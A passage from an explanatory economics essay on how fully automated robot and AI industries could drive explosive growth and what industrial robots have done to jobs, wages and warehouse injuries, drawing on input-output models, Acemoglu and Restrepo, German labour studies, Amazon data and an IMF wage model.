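But for each dollar of output, the materials industry uses up 20 cents of its own materials and needs $1.50 of capital. To make $100 of machines, the economy also has to make $50 of materials. The machine industry holds $50 of capital and the materials industry holds $75, for a total of $125, of which $12.50 wears out each year. That leaves $87.50 of new machines and a growth rate of 87.5 / 125 = 0.7 per year. Counting the suppliers lengthens the doubling time from under eight months to a year. Forethought's comparison of manufacturing output with manufacturing capital leaves out this effect.

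Binder makes the same calculation for 398 American industries. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

In matrix form, *x* is the list of every industry's yearly output. The matrix *A* gives the materials that each industry uses up per dollar of output, *B* gives the capital goods it holds, and *D* gives the goods that replace worn-out capital. If nobody consumes anything, all output goes to these uses:

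x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt)

When every industry grows at the same rate *g*, the outputs keep fixed proportions *v*, and the equation becomes:

(I − A − D)v = gBv

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, which applies to matrices without negative entries, identifies one growth rate whose mix *v* has a positive output for every industry. This is the von Neumann rate, and in the two-industry example it is 0.7, with $2 of machines for every $1 of materials.

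### What Binder finds

Binder adds two more industries, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres, and replaces all human labour with their products. If plants run as they do now, the economy grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.56 a year, which raises output by 75% in a year and doubles it in 1.2 years. With "emergency" utilisation, in which plants run around the clock except for maintenance, the rate is 0.79 and output doubles in just under 11 months.

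The next table starts from free labour and adds one cost at a time.

| Cost added | Growth rate, plants run as now | Doubling time | Growth rate, emergency utilisation | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
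| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Results for other rich countries are broadly similar. With free labour, the rate ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. Binder excludes Britain and Ireland from this range because of problems with their data. Running plants harder would also wear out some machines sooner, but he finds this would lower the emergency rate by only about 0.025.

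The cost of robots has surprisingly little effect on growth. Even if robot bodies and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy doubles in 2.1 years with plants run as they are now. Binder assumes that one robot working day and night replaces about four full-time workers. At 40% of human speed, it would replace fewer than two, so the same work would need two and a half times as many robots. That would raise costs by much less than tenfold, so slow robots would barely delay explosive growth, as long as they didn't need people to attend them.

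The amount of computing each robot needs is less certain. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that a million billion operations a second could match a human brain, but the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, so a tenfold test does not cover all of it. π0.7 can't yet do most jobs, and if it uses the network that generates pictures, it needs very roughly six times as much computing per robot as Binder assumes.

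Some researchers think advanced chips would run short first, because chip plants take a long time to build and need extremely specialised machines, such as the lithography equipment that prints the finest circuits. Money would not be the obstacle, since data centres make up only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Binder replies that the economy could start more plants earlier, and he doubts that chips would be the limit. But he says he has not studied the problem in detail, and his tables could miss it by counting chipmaking as part of a larger industry. A chip shortage might well delay later doublings but not the first few.

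### Why the first doubling takes longer

Today's economy would have to produce a different mix of goods to grow at these rates. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery would rise from 1.1% of American output to 17.1%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robots would make up only 1.4%. The early shortage would be of the machine tools and building materials needed to make everything else.

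Binder therefore models the change industry by industry, keeping people's consumption at its present level. He uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as a measure of the whole economy because every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital.

| Utilities output | Plants run as now | Emergency utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times today's | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
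| 8 times today's | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The first doubling takes longest, and later ones approach the von Neumann rate. The emergency case would produce about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Denain and Rivière's plausible range would produce about 4 to 8 million humanoids in the three years after a surge, so the two accounts are fairly close at first.

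These times assume that new capital is put to use as soon as it is made. Delays greatly slow a fast-growing economy, because the steel tied up in a half-built factory could have been used to make more steel. In the one-product economy, an average delay of six months would cut the growth rate from 0.525 to about 0.42 and lengthen the doubling time from 1.3 to 1.6 years. In Binder's model of the transition, the same delay raises the emergency figure for the first doubling from 2.4 years to about four. If the delay is a year and owners reinvest only 30% of output, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

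Regulation could delay the process in two ways. A five-year ban would postpone the explosion by five years, but output would then double as quickly as it would have without the ban. Rules that slow every new building would lower the growth rate. If they stretched the average wait for a building from six months to two years, the emergency growth rate would fall from 0.66 to 0.48, and output would take about 17 months to double instead of 13.

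Strict rules in most places might not stop the process either. In a simplified model, Binder finds that an automated sector receiving 13% of national output as investment could match the rest of the economy in about five years. With only 0.1%, it would take about twelve. Exponential growth makes up for a small start, so one permissive region could matter a great deal. But that region would need machines, chips and magnets that other countries make, and those countries could refuse to sell them. Binder models an economy that can supply itself, so the model doesn't account for such a refusal.

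### Oil, copper and solar power

Oil is the only resource Binder expects to run truly short. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil. He estimates that doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the remaining 1,500 billion barrels, and that a fivefold increase would take more oil than is left. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. The oil figures deserve some caution because they come from appendices that Binder wrote with heavy AI assistance and describes as less polished than the main text.

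Switching to electricity would slow growth but not end it. At projected 2030 costs and emergency utilisation, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a growth rate of 0.50 a year with nuclear power, which means a doubling time of 1.4 years. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, the rate is 0.45 and the doubling time 1.5 years. The solar figure is too optimistic, because emergency utilisation means running factories through the night, and four hours of storage would not last until morning.

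Solar power slows growth because panels cost a lot up front. In a later calculation, Binder finds that a solar power industry would take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. An economy that runs on solar power can't grow faster than 1 / 1.6, or about 0.64 a year, however cheap its robots are.

Poorer metal ores would slow growth only slightly. Mined copper ore contained about 2% metal in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Doubling the economy would push the worst ore in use down to about 0.37%, so producing a tonne of copper would require a third more rock. But mining copper and similar metals uses so little of the economy's capital that even a tenfold rise in its capital needs would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.77. Aluminium, which is far more abundant, can also substitute for copper. Dysprosium, a rare earth used in heat-resistant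 magnets, is harder to replace. It occurs in small amounts alongside other rare earths, so to get enough of it, miners would have to dig up far more of the others than anyone wanted.

### Who would buy all this?

An economy could at first double every year without consumers buying twice as much every year, because most of its output would go to other producers. A steel mill would sell to a machine builder, which would sell to another steel mill, and so on. Investors would still have to expect that somebody would eventually want what the mills could make.

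Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, so at the full rate ordinary consumption could absorb the growth for three or four years after the slow start. Whether people without wages could afford the goods depends on who owns the robots. Binder expects rivalry between companies and between countries to keep reinvestment high, and military competition could certainly consume a lot of steel, but governments could also decide that they had enough.

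Consumption would slow growth well before people had everything they wanted. An economy that reinvests half its output would double about every 20 months. Economists often model the choice between consuming now and later with Ramsey's formula:

growth = (λ − ρ)/θ

Here *λ* is the von Neumann rate, *ρ* measures impatience, and *θ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a small amount now and a large amount later. With λ = 0.59, ρ = 0.05 and θ = 1.5, growth is 0.36 and the economy doubles in 1.9 years. Estimates of θ run from about 1 to 2, but they come from people whose incomes grew by a few per cent a year, so they may be a poor guide to an economy that doubles every year or two.

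### Learning curves and old steel mills

The analysis so far assumes that technology stays the same. But manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it, and a learning curve describes how far costs fall with each doubling of production. If robots and everything needed to build them took half as much work to make, the number of robots would grow at twice the rate.

Forethought collects estimates of how many times production must double to halve a product's cost. The figure is about three for the economy as a whole and one to ten for chemicals. Computer chips are a famous exception at 0.2. For robots, an investment firm estimates one doubling but does not publish its data, and Forethought expects between one and five.

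Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and that costs and doubling time both halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. There would then be 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years. The pattern could not continue indefinitely, because it would produce infinitely many robots within six years. Forethought uses biology to suggest a limit on how fast robots could double, noting that rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days.

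Unlike rats, however, robots would need to build industrial equipment, such as steel mills, to make more of themselves. Every kind of equipment involved would have to improve, and Forethought concedes that one type with a poor learning curve could hold back all the others. Past cost reductions also came partly from research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* discusses evidence that research productivity is falling sharply, a problem for any forecast that relies on accelerating invention. That decline would not affect Binder's basic rates, since he assumes no new inventions.

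Binder thinks growth could speed up even with existing technology. Automated factories would not need offices, canteens or cabs for drivers. They could also return to older production methods if robot labour is cheap and equipment is scarce. A 1947 steel mill, for example, used many more workers than a modern one but less equipment per tonne, so it would be the better design under those conditions. He estimates that such changes could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. This estimate is more speculative than his one-year figure because it combines methods from different decades that nobody has run together.

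### The work that still needs people

All of these growth rates assume full automation without showing that it will happen. Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation won't arrive, but he regards that as a claim about technology, not economics. A reader who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that his analyses show explosive growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

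An industrial explosion needs machines that can mine, build, smelt and assemble, but it could proceed with human doctors and babysitters. Even a few industrial tasks that resist automation could slow it, however. In a very preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that such "weak links" restrain explosive growth. For example, if every pump needs both machining and a human inspection, faster machining stops raising output once the inspectors can't keep up.

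Binder answers that people freed from the other tasks could do the inspecting. If humans are still needed for one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran out, and by then someone would probably have automated the last tasks. This argument works if almost anyone can learn the remaining work. It is less convincing if that work is repairing lithography machines, which a laid-off packer can't learn in a few months.

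The same arithmetic applies to robots that need help. If one person can supervise ten robots, and each robot works at 40% of human speed, a worker who becomes a supervisor gets the work of four people done. Moving every industrial worker into supervision would raise the amount of work done fourfold, which is only two doublings, and further growth would require more people or better robots. With 100 robots per supervisor, all working at human speed, the limit would be a hundredfold increase, or between six and seven doublings.

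## What industrial robots did to jobs and wages

Industrial robots could do only a few factory tasks, and they spread slowly enough for economists to track their effects on people. In the United States, places with more exposure to robots lost jobs and pay relative to other places. Germany also lost factory jobs, but new service jobs made up for them. Neither country lost many jobs overall, though some workers and towns suffered large losses.

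### Displacement and the productivity effect

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) treats production as a list of tasks. When robots become able to do another task, employers stop needing people for it, which is the displacement effect. Robots also have a productivity effect because they make production cheaper. Customers then buy more of the product or have money left over for other things, so employers need more people for the tasks robots cannot do.

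Suppose a factory has 100 workers, ten on each of ten tasks, and their wages are its only cost. Robots take over two tasks, which displaces 20 workers. Suppose also that customers keep spending the same total on the product. If the robots cost 90% as much as the workers they replace, the price falls by 2%, sales rise by about 2%, and the factory needs 82 people. If the robots cost almost nothing, the price falls by 20%, sales rise by 25%, and the factory needs 100 people again.

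A robot that is barely cheaper than a person is worse for workers than one that is far cheaper. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation lowers employment and wages when it saves little, and can raise both when it saves a lot. A slow humanoid that saves its owner only about a dollar per hour of work replaced is close to the worst case for workers.

Most other investment has no displacement effect in this model. A better drill makes a worker more productive but does not take over the job of drilling. Consistent with this, Acemoglu and Restrepo found no loss of jobs or wages from computers or from capital in general. One of them told MIT Sloan that automation generally doesn't "bring shared prosperity" by itself and has to come with other technologies that create jobs.

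American industries that added more robots produced more with fewer people. Between 1992 and 2007, each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall of 0.8 percentage points in an industry's labour share, the fraction of its income that workers receive. This correlation is based on only 19 industries and does not prove that robots caused the fall.

### Measuring a town's exposure to robots

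To get closer to cause and effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. No one had counted the robots in each zone, so they estimated its exposure from the industries it had:

exposure = sum over industries of (share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers)

They first subtract the robots that an industry would have added just by growing. If an industry started with 10 robots per thousand workers and its output rose by 20%, they subtract two robots per thousand workers from the increase.

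Here is an example with two imaginary towns.

| Industry | Robots added per thousand workers | Share of jobs, Town A | Share of jobs, Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 30 | 20% | 2% |
| Food | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| Everything else | 0 | 70% | 88% |
| **Exposure** | | **6.5** | **1.1** |

Town A's exposure is 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.5 robots per thousand workers. If its employment then falls further than Town B's, robots are a possible reason.

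Job losses in places that adopted robots can have other causes. An American carmaker may buy robots because its union has won higher pay, and the higher pay may itself reduce employment. A recession in Detroit may reduce both jobs and robot purchases. To separate the effect of robots from these other causes, Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in adopting robots. A pay deal in Michigan does not make a Swedish factory buy robots, so when an industry adopts them in both places, better technology is the more likely reason. Germany was so far ahead that they left it out of their main measure. They also used each commuting zone's mix of industries in 1970, before robots could have changed it.

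The method would fail if something else, such as weak demand for cars, had hit the same industries in both the United States and Europe. But output grew fastest in the industries that added the most robots, and the exposed zones had no unusual trends in jobs or wages between 1970 and 1990.

I find the dominance of a single industry more worrying, because carmaking's share of local jobs explains 67% of the variation in exposure between zones.

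Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated similar effects for robots in the car industry and robots in other industries, with the employment rate falling by 0.46 percentage points per robot for cars and 0.37 for the rest. The second estimate is imprecise, but its range of roughly 0.14 to 0.60 does not include zero.

### What one more robot did

Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population with a job by 0.39 percentage points and average wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no exposure to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures imply about 1,650 people for every 1,000 workers, so that is about six fewer jobs per robot.

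The estimate of six jobs lost per robot includes indirect losses, so it does not mean that one welding arm does the work of six people. People who lose their jobs or take a pay cut spend less near home, and construction, shops and personal services in exposed zones also lost jobs.

The losses varied widely between areas. The gap between Detroit, near the top of the range, and West Palm Beach, Florida, near the bottom, was about nine robots per thousand workers. That implies an employment rate 3.5 to 4 percentage points lower and wages 7% to 8% lower in Detroit.

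Few people seem to have moved away in response. About three-quarters of those without work stopped looking for it, while the rest kept looking, and more people claimed retirement and disability benefits. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites recent work by Di Giacomo and Lerch that also found that some displaced workers later receive disability benefits. Taxpayers elsewhere therefore cover part of the local loss.

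### Why a local loss is not a national loss

Comparing zones shows only how much worse one place did than another. If robots in Michigan make cars cheaper, drivers in Nebraska might spend what they save at local restaurants, which then hire more staff. Those jobs are a gain for the country, but they widen the gap between the two places and so make the robots look more harmful. Profits from the robots may also go to shareholders far from the factory.

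Acemoglu and Restrepo used their model to add these gains back. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the nationwide employment rate by about 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42%. Older articles may quote different numbers because their 2017 working paper gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 points for employment and 0.25% to 0.5% for wages. The national estimates are less certain than the local ones because they depend on assumptions about how places trade with each other.

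The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. The implied national loss over those 14 years is therefore about 3.3 jobs per thousand, or a third of one per cent. National employment rises and falls by more than that for many other reasons, so the loss would be very hard to see without comparing places.

Sequeira, Garrido and Santos (2020), in *Robots are not always bad for employment and wages*, analysed American commuting zones over the same period and concluded that the effect on employment turns positive above a certain level of robot use. One of Acemoglu and Restrepo's own checks weakly supports this. When they left out the 1% of zones with the highest exposure, the estimated loss per robot grew by about a quarter, so the effect may be milder where robots are most common. But the difference is well within the margin of error, and most of the omitted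 zones are in Michigan, so the evidence is too narrow to support a general rule.

### Germany: factory jobs lost, service jobs gained

Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States. Its car industry added more than 100 robots per thousand workers between 1994 and 2014. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied much the same method to German counties over the same period.

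They also found displacement in manufacturing, though about half as strong as in the United States. *German Robots*, an earlier version of the paper, estimated that each robot destroyed two manufacturing jobs. But total local employment did not fall, because new service jobs, especially in firms serving other businesses, made up for the loss.

Dauth and colleagues used social security records to follow individual workers, which the American data did not allow. Most people who already worked in a factory did not lose their jobs to robots. They were more likely to stay at the same plant, where they moved to new tasks that were better paid and less routine. Young people bore most of the adjustment. Factories had fewer openings for them, so more of them started out in services, and more chose college or university over vocational training.

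Average earnings hardly changed, but workers who stayed at their plant earned more, while those who had to leave lost substantial earnings and did not easily recover. Managers and technical scientists gained, and machine operators lost. These differences did not follow education closely, so two similar workers at different plants could end up with very different earnings.

Unions may partly explain why Germany did better, since the displacement was concentrated in areas where they were weak. Germany also builds and sells robots. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, its robot-related exports per worker were more than six times those of the United States, so Germany probably also had some of the jobs in making robots. Neither explanation establishes whether another country could copy the result. The German study compares places with one another, so a local effect of zero does not prove that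 the national effect was zero.

### Firms that grow while their competitors shrink

Factories that adopt robots may well hire more people as a result. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* summarises firm-level studies from France, by Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, and from Spain, by Koch, Manuylov and Smolka. In both countries, firms that adopted robots expanded at the expense of their competitors.

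Suppose two firms each employ 100 people to make 1,000 chairs. Firm A buys robots, so it needs only 6 workers per 100 chairs instead of 10. It cuts its price and takes customers from Firm B.

| | Chairs before | Workers before | Chairs after | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A (robots) | 1,000 | 100 | 1,800 | 108 |
| Firm B (no robots) | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 50 |
| Total | 2,000 | 200 | 2,300 | 158 |

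Firm A has hired eight people, but the industry has lost 42 jobs. A researcher who compared the two firms would find that the one with robots employs more than twice as many people, and might conclude that robots create jobs. In practice, whether total employment falls depends on how much more customers buy at the lower price. If Firm B is in another country and exports its chairs, the jobs are lost there, which gives Firm A's government a reason to welcome robots even when they reduce employment worldwide.

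### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon has more robots than any other organisation. It started in 2012 by buying Kiva Systems, whose wheeled robots bring whole shelves to workers. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports that Amazon announced its millionth robot in June 2025 and had about 1.58 million employees at the end of that year, including those who work outside its warehouses.

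The American estimate of 3.3 lost jobs per robot does not apply to Amazon's robots, because it would mean 3.3 million lost jobs, more than twice the company's entire workforce. According to BTW Media, most of the fleet moves shelves, racks or packages inside buildings designed for it, and such machines reduce the walking workers do more than they reduce the number of workers.

Robotic arms come closer to replacing workers. A manager at Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, estimated that one Robin arm could sort as many packages as two to seven people. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reports that Amazon expects to more than double its number of robotic arms this year. Its newest arm, Vulcan, has force sensors that give it a sense of touch, but Amazon does not plan to use it more widely until 2027. In a trial that BTW Media describes, Vulcan succeeded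 in 90.9% of its attempts to take an item off a shelf. It completed only 4,690 of the 6,561 requests assigned to it, or about 71.5%, because the system postponed some requests before the arm attempted them.

In October 2025, the New York Times reported on leaked Amazon documents. According to Fortune (2025), the documents showed that robots could let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, about 13% of its American workforce, and save about 30 cents on each item. Amazon reportedly aimed to automate 75% of its operations. Thubron (2026), in *Amazon's latest round of layoffs hits its robotics unit*, gives a longer-term figure of more than 600,000 positions by 2033.

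Amazon disputed this account. Its spokesperson Kelly Nantel said the documents seemed to reflect "the perspective of just one team" and not the company's overall hiring strategy, according to Black Enterprise's *Amazon Has Plans To Shift 600K Jobs To Robots*. She also pointed to plans to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season. Seasonal hiring is weak evidence about permanent jobs in 2033, but she may be right that the documents show one team's projection rather than a company plan. Robot projects can also fail. Thubron reports that Amazon shelved Blue Jay, a robot with several arms, a few months after presenting it, because it was expensive to build and difficult to install.

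When robots let a company hire fewer people, the effect is hard to observe because nobody is dismissed. IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) reports that Amazon's Tracy warehouse grew from about 1,000 employees when it opened in 2023 to more than 3,000. Amazon attributes the growth mainly to demand. A new warehouse would normally add staff as it fills up, so this does not show that robots create jobs. Amazon says its newest warehouses are about 25% more productive. If that means 25% more orders per worker, they need 20% fewer people for the same number of orders, and orders must grow by 25% to keep employment level.

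Robots are unlikely to cause that much growth. A saving of 30 cents is 1.5% of the price of a $20 item, so customers would not buy much more even if Amazon passed it all on. Amazon's workforce could still grow for other reasons, such as faster delivery or a bigger range of products. As with the chair makers, some of that growth would probably come at the expense of shops and warehouses that lose customers to Amazon.

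Robots also create some jobs inside the warehouse. Amazon reports about 30% more maintenance, reliability and engineering roles at its advanced sites. After two weeks of training and some time shadowing others, one former picker in Tracy now monitors the machines and sends colleagues to clear jams. This change is similar to that of the German workers who moved to new tasks at the same plant. But a 30% rise in a small group of jobs may add far fewer jobs than a 20% fall in a large group removes. For example, a warehouse with 900 pickers and packers and 100 technicians would gain 30 jobs and lose 180.

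### Fewer serious injuries, more minor ones

The manager in Tracy used to walk about ten miles a day as a picker, and robots have removed most of that walking. Amazon has at times also raised the targets for picking and stowing, according to a later article in Fortune (2025). A worker who no longer walks between shelves can repeat the same reach many more times an hour.

The best evidence on how warehouse robots affect injuries is a study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, published in *ILR Review* in April 2025. According to IBTimes UK, they compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its conventional ones, partly using records from more than 150 sites between 2016 and 2019. The robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, such as strains. In online comments the researchers examined, some workers said their targets for picking items were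 two or three times as high as at conventional sites, though nobody verified these comments.

Whether total injuries rise depends on the ratio of severe to non-severe injuries before robots are introduced. Suppose a conventional warehouse has 100 severe injuries and 52 non-severe ones. Robots would prevent 40 severe injuries and add 40 non-severe ones, so the total would stay the same. If the warehouse started with more than 52 non-severe injuries, the total would rise. The warehouses also differed in other ways, so the study does not prove that a particular kind of robot caused the injuries.

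The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found higher injury rates at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its conventional ones. iProUP's *Amazon amplía su flota de robots y crecen las dudas* reports Amazon's objection that these data are old, and they do cover only 2017 to 2020. Amazon also says its worldwide rate of recordable incidents fell by 43% between 2019 and 2025, but that figure combines warehouses with and without robots, so it doesn't show whether the robotic ones still have higher injury rates. Amazon could settle much of the dispute by publishing current injury rates for each type of warehouse, along with the number of items workers must handle per hour.

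Factory robots in China seem to have made work safer for the people most likely to do dangerous jobs. *Pain or Anxiety* (2023) links greater exposure to robots with less illness and injury among less educated workers and among young ones, but finds no clear effect on highly educated or older workers. It attributes the improvement to robots taking over hazardous tasks and pushing people towards safer occupations. Wages have to be measured separately, because some people who move to safer jobs may be paid less.

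### Robots that can learn many tasks

Robots that learn would probably first affect many of the same people. *How exposed is work to robotics* (2026) scores occupations by how much their work overlaps with what robots can do. Exposure is 0.85 standard deviations above average in the jobs that require the least education and 1.22 below average in those that require the most. It is also higher in jobs that pay less or need less creativity. But exposure does not necessarily harm workers, and exposed Germans who stayed at their plants often ended up with better work.

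The German result depended on other jobs being available. Factory robots could weld and paint, but they could not clean an office, stock a shop or drive a van, so people could still do that work. A robot that learned such tasks could compete for service jobs too, and it might also learn the new tasks that factories gave their existing workers. The two main ways Germans avoided unemployment would then work less well, even if the robots made goods cheaper for everyone.

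The effect on workers also depends on how fast robots are adopted. German factories adopted them over two decades, and much of the adjustment came from young people choosing different careers. If robots took over as many tasks in five years, far fewer young people would be choosing careers in that time, and more of the adjustment would fall on mid-career workers, who lost the most when they had to leave a plant.

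Acemoglu and Restrepo cite an estimate that about two-thirds of an industrial robot's cost goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain it. If learned control removed much of that expense, robots would become worthwhile for small firms that never bought them, and displacement would spread. But the larger savings would also strengthen the productivity effect. We can't tell from the historical estimates which effect would be larger, because they come from robots that saved a particular amount on a particular set of tasks.

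*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) also cautions that AI might affect wages and unemployment differently from industrial robots. Displaced factory workers or their children might look for desk jobs just as those jobs are shrinking too. Neither the American nor the German data cover a period when machines were taking over both kinds of work.

Even within Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the effect of automating one more task depends on how many tasks people still do. If *θ* is the share of an industry's tasks that robots can do, a small increase *dθ* displaces this fraction of its remaining workers:

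dθ / (1 − θ)

When people do every task, automating 1% of all tasks displaces 1% of workers. When robots already do 90% of the tasks, automating another 1% of all tasks displaces 10% of the remaining workers, and output would have to grow by about 11% to keep them all employed. The American estimates come from the beginning of this process, when even the most exposed zones had added only about ten robots per thousand workers. If robots could do every task, θ would be 1 and no tasks would be left to create demand for workers, so modeling wages under full automation requires a different approach.

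## Wages and ownership if robots could do all physical work

If a robot could do any physical job as well as a person, employers would compare each worker's wage with the cost of running a robot for the same time. No worker could earn much more than that cost for long. Economists who have modelled such an economy disagree about whether average pay would rise or fall, but most expect workers to receive a smaller share of total income.

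### When AI can plan but robots are scarce

AI may take over desk work years before there are enough robots for manual work. Forethought calls this period "AI-directed human labour". Workers would wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch what they did and advise them in real time. An apprentice electrician could hear through an earpiece which cable to connect next. AI would also redesign production in whole factories and coordinate large projects.

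Forethought multiplies three rough gains to estimate how far physical output could rise.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | A firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers move to manual jobs |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. This estimate is probably too high. Top firms are productive partly because they hire good workers and own good machines. The first two factors therefore overlap, and advice alone can't give every firm the best machines. Twice as many workers would also need more tools and materials. In a standard production function where machinery earns a third of income, 12 times as much effective labour with the same machinery would raise output only about fivefold.

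Demand for manual workers could still rise a good deal. Suppose a builder spends half the budget on architects, surveyors and managers. If AI does their work almost for free, the same budget pays for twice as many bricklayers. Investors would also want people to build the first robot factories. Binder expects this boom to raise the prices of physical goods at first, which would offset part of any pay rise for workers.

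Former office workers would compete for the same jobs. If the number of available bricklayers doubled, their pay would rise if employers wanted three times as many at today's wage, but fall if employers wanted only one and a half times as many. Skilled manual workers could lose out even during a boom, because an electrician earns more than a labourer largely for knowing what to do, and a newcomer could get much of that knowledge through the earpiece.

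### What an hour of robot work costs

While robots are scarce, their owners can rent them out for almost as much as a worker costs, say $30 an hour. The profit would lead companies to build more robots, and competition between owners would push the rent down towards the cost of owning and running one. If robots are perfect substitutes for workers, meaning that employers don't care which one does the job, a worker's pay has to fall with the rent.

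The hourly cost of owning a robot is

c = P(δ + r)/H

where *P* is its price, *δ* the share of its value that it loses each year, *r* the interest rate and *H* the hours it works in a year. A $30,000 robot with 20% depreciation and 10% interest costs $9,000 a year. If it never stops, it works 8,760 hours, so each hour costs $1.03.

Interest rates could be far higher in an economy that doubles every year, because nobody would lend at 10% if the same money could build factories that return 80%. At 80% interest, the robot costs $30,000 a year, or $3.42 an hour. Rapid growth therefore protects workers a little by making robots more expensive to own.

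The next table adds running costs based on illustrative assumptions: half a kilowatt of power at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, yearly repairs at 15% of the robot's price, and one data-centre processor rented at $2 an hour.

| Cost per hour | 10% interest | 80% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the robot | $1.03 | $3.42 |
| Electricity | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| Repairs | $0.51 | $0.51 |
| Computing | $2.00 | $2.00 |
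| Total | $3.62 | $6.01 |

Computing is the largest item at ordinary interest rates. It would also cost more at 80% interest, since processors are capital too.

Wages could be higher if robots worked more slowly than people. At 40% of human speed, a robot would do an hour's worth of human work for $9.05 instead of $3.62, which is still less than a third of a $30 hourly wage. Many people in poorer countries already earn less than $3.62 an hour, so they would face competition from robots later.

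If the law sets a minimum wage above the robot's cost, employers would stop hiring people for that work rather than cut their pay. Most economic models leave this out by assuming everyone finds a job at some wage. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of models of AI and growth, Trammell and Korinek (2023) warn that widespread unemployment may become important if wages fall drastically.

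### The IMF model: decades of lower pay

The rental limit applies once robots are plentiful. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution? (The Correct Answer is Yes)*, a 2018 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Berg, Buffie and Zanna, models how pay would change before then.

The model economy has workers, robots (including computers and AI software) and traditional capital, such as buildings and ordinary machines. Workers and robots supply labour services, which firms combine with traditional capital. Workers spend everything they earn, so a separate group of capitalists does all the saving and owns all the capital.

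When robots improve, they compete with workers and immediately push pay down. But they also make traditional capital, such as warehouses, more profitable. A warehouse earns more if robots can fill it all night, so investors build more warehouses. These eventually need more workers too, and pay recovers, but only after a lot of new building.

The size of each effect depends on how easily robots can replace workers. Economists measure this with an elasticity of substitution, *σ₂*. An elasticity of 2.5 means that when robots become 1% cheaper relative to workers, firms use 2.5% more robots per worker. Pay falls at first if

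σ₂ > σ₁/θ

Here *σ₁* is the elasticity between traditional capital and labour services, and *θ* is traditional capital's share of costs. With the model's usual values of 0.5 and 0.35, pay falls if σ₂ is above 1.43. Nobody has measured σ₂ directly, but calculations from past data on computers put it at roughly 2.1 to 3.3, and it would probably be higher for machines that can do whole jobs. Pay is therefore likely to fall, but this isn't certain, because estimates of σ₁ go up to 1.2, which would raise the threshold to 3.4.

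In one scenario, robots gradually become three times as productive and σ₂ is 2.5. Capitalists put so much money into robots that traditional capital shrinks by 4% in five years. Pay stays below its starting level for 20 years. In the long run, pay rises by 24% and output by 71%. The recovery in pay comes entirely from growth in traditional capital, without which pay would end up 11% below its starting level.

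When robots can replace people more easily, the slump is deeper and the eventual gain is larger. The next table comes from a version of the model in which robots become twice as productive but compete with people for only some tasks.

| Elasticity between robots and workers | Pay at its lowest | Pay in the long run | Output in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.8% | +6.7% | +12.9% |
| 10 | −21.8% | +52.8% | +151.3% |

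The low-pay period usually lasts from 20 to more than 50 years. With an elasticity of 20, robots that become just 20% more productive keep pay below its old level for over 280 years. That forecast is too long to take literally, but a gain that arrives so late would not help today's workers.

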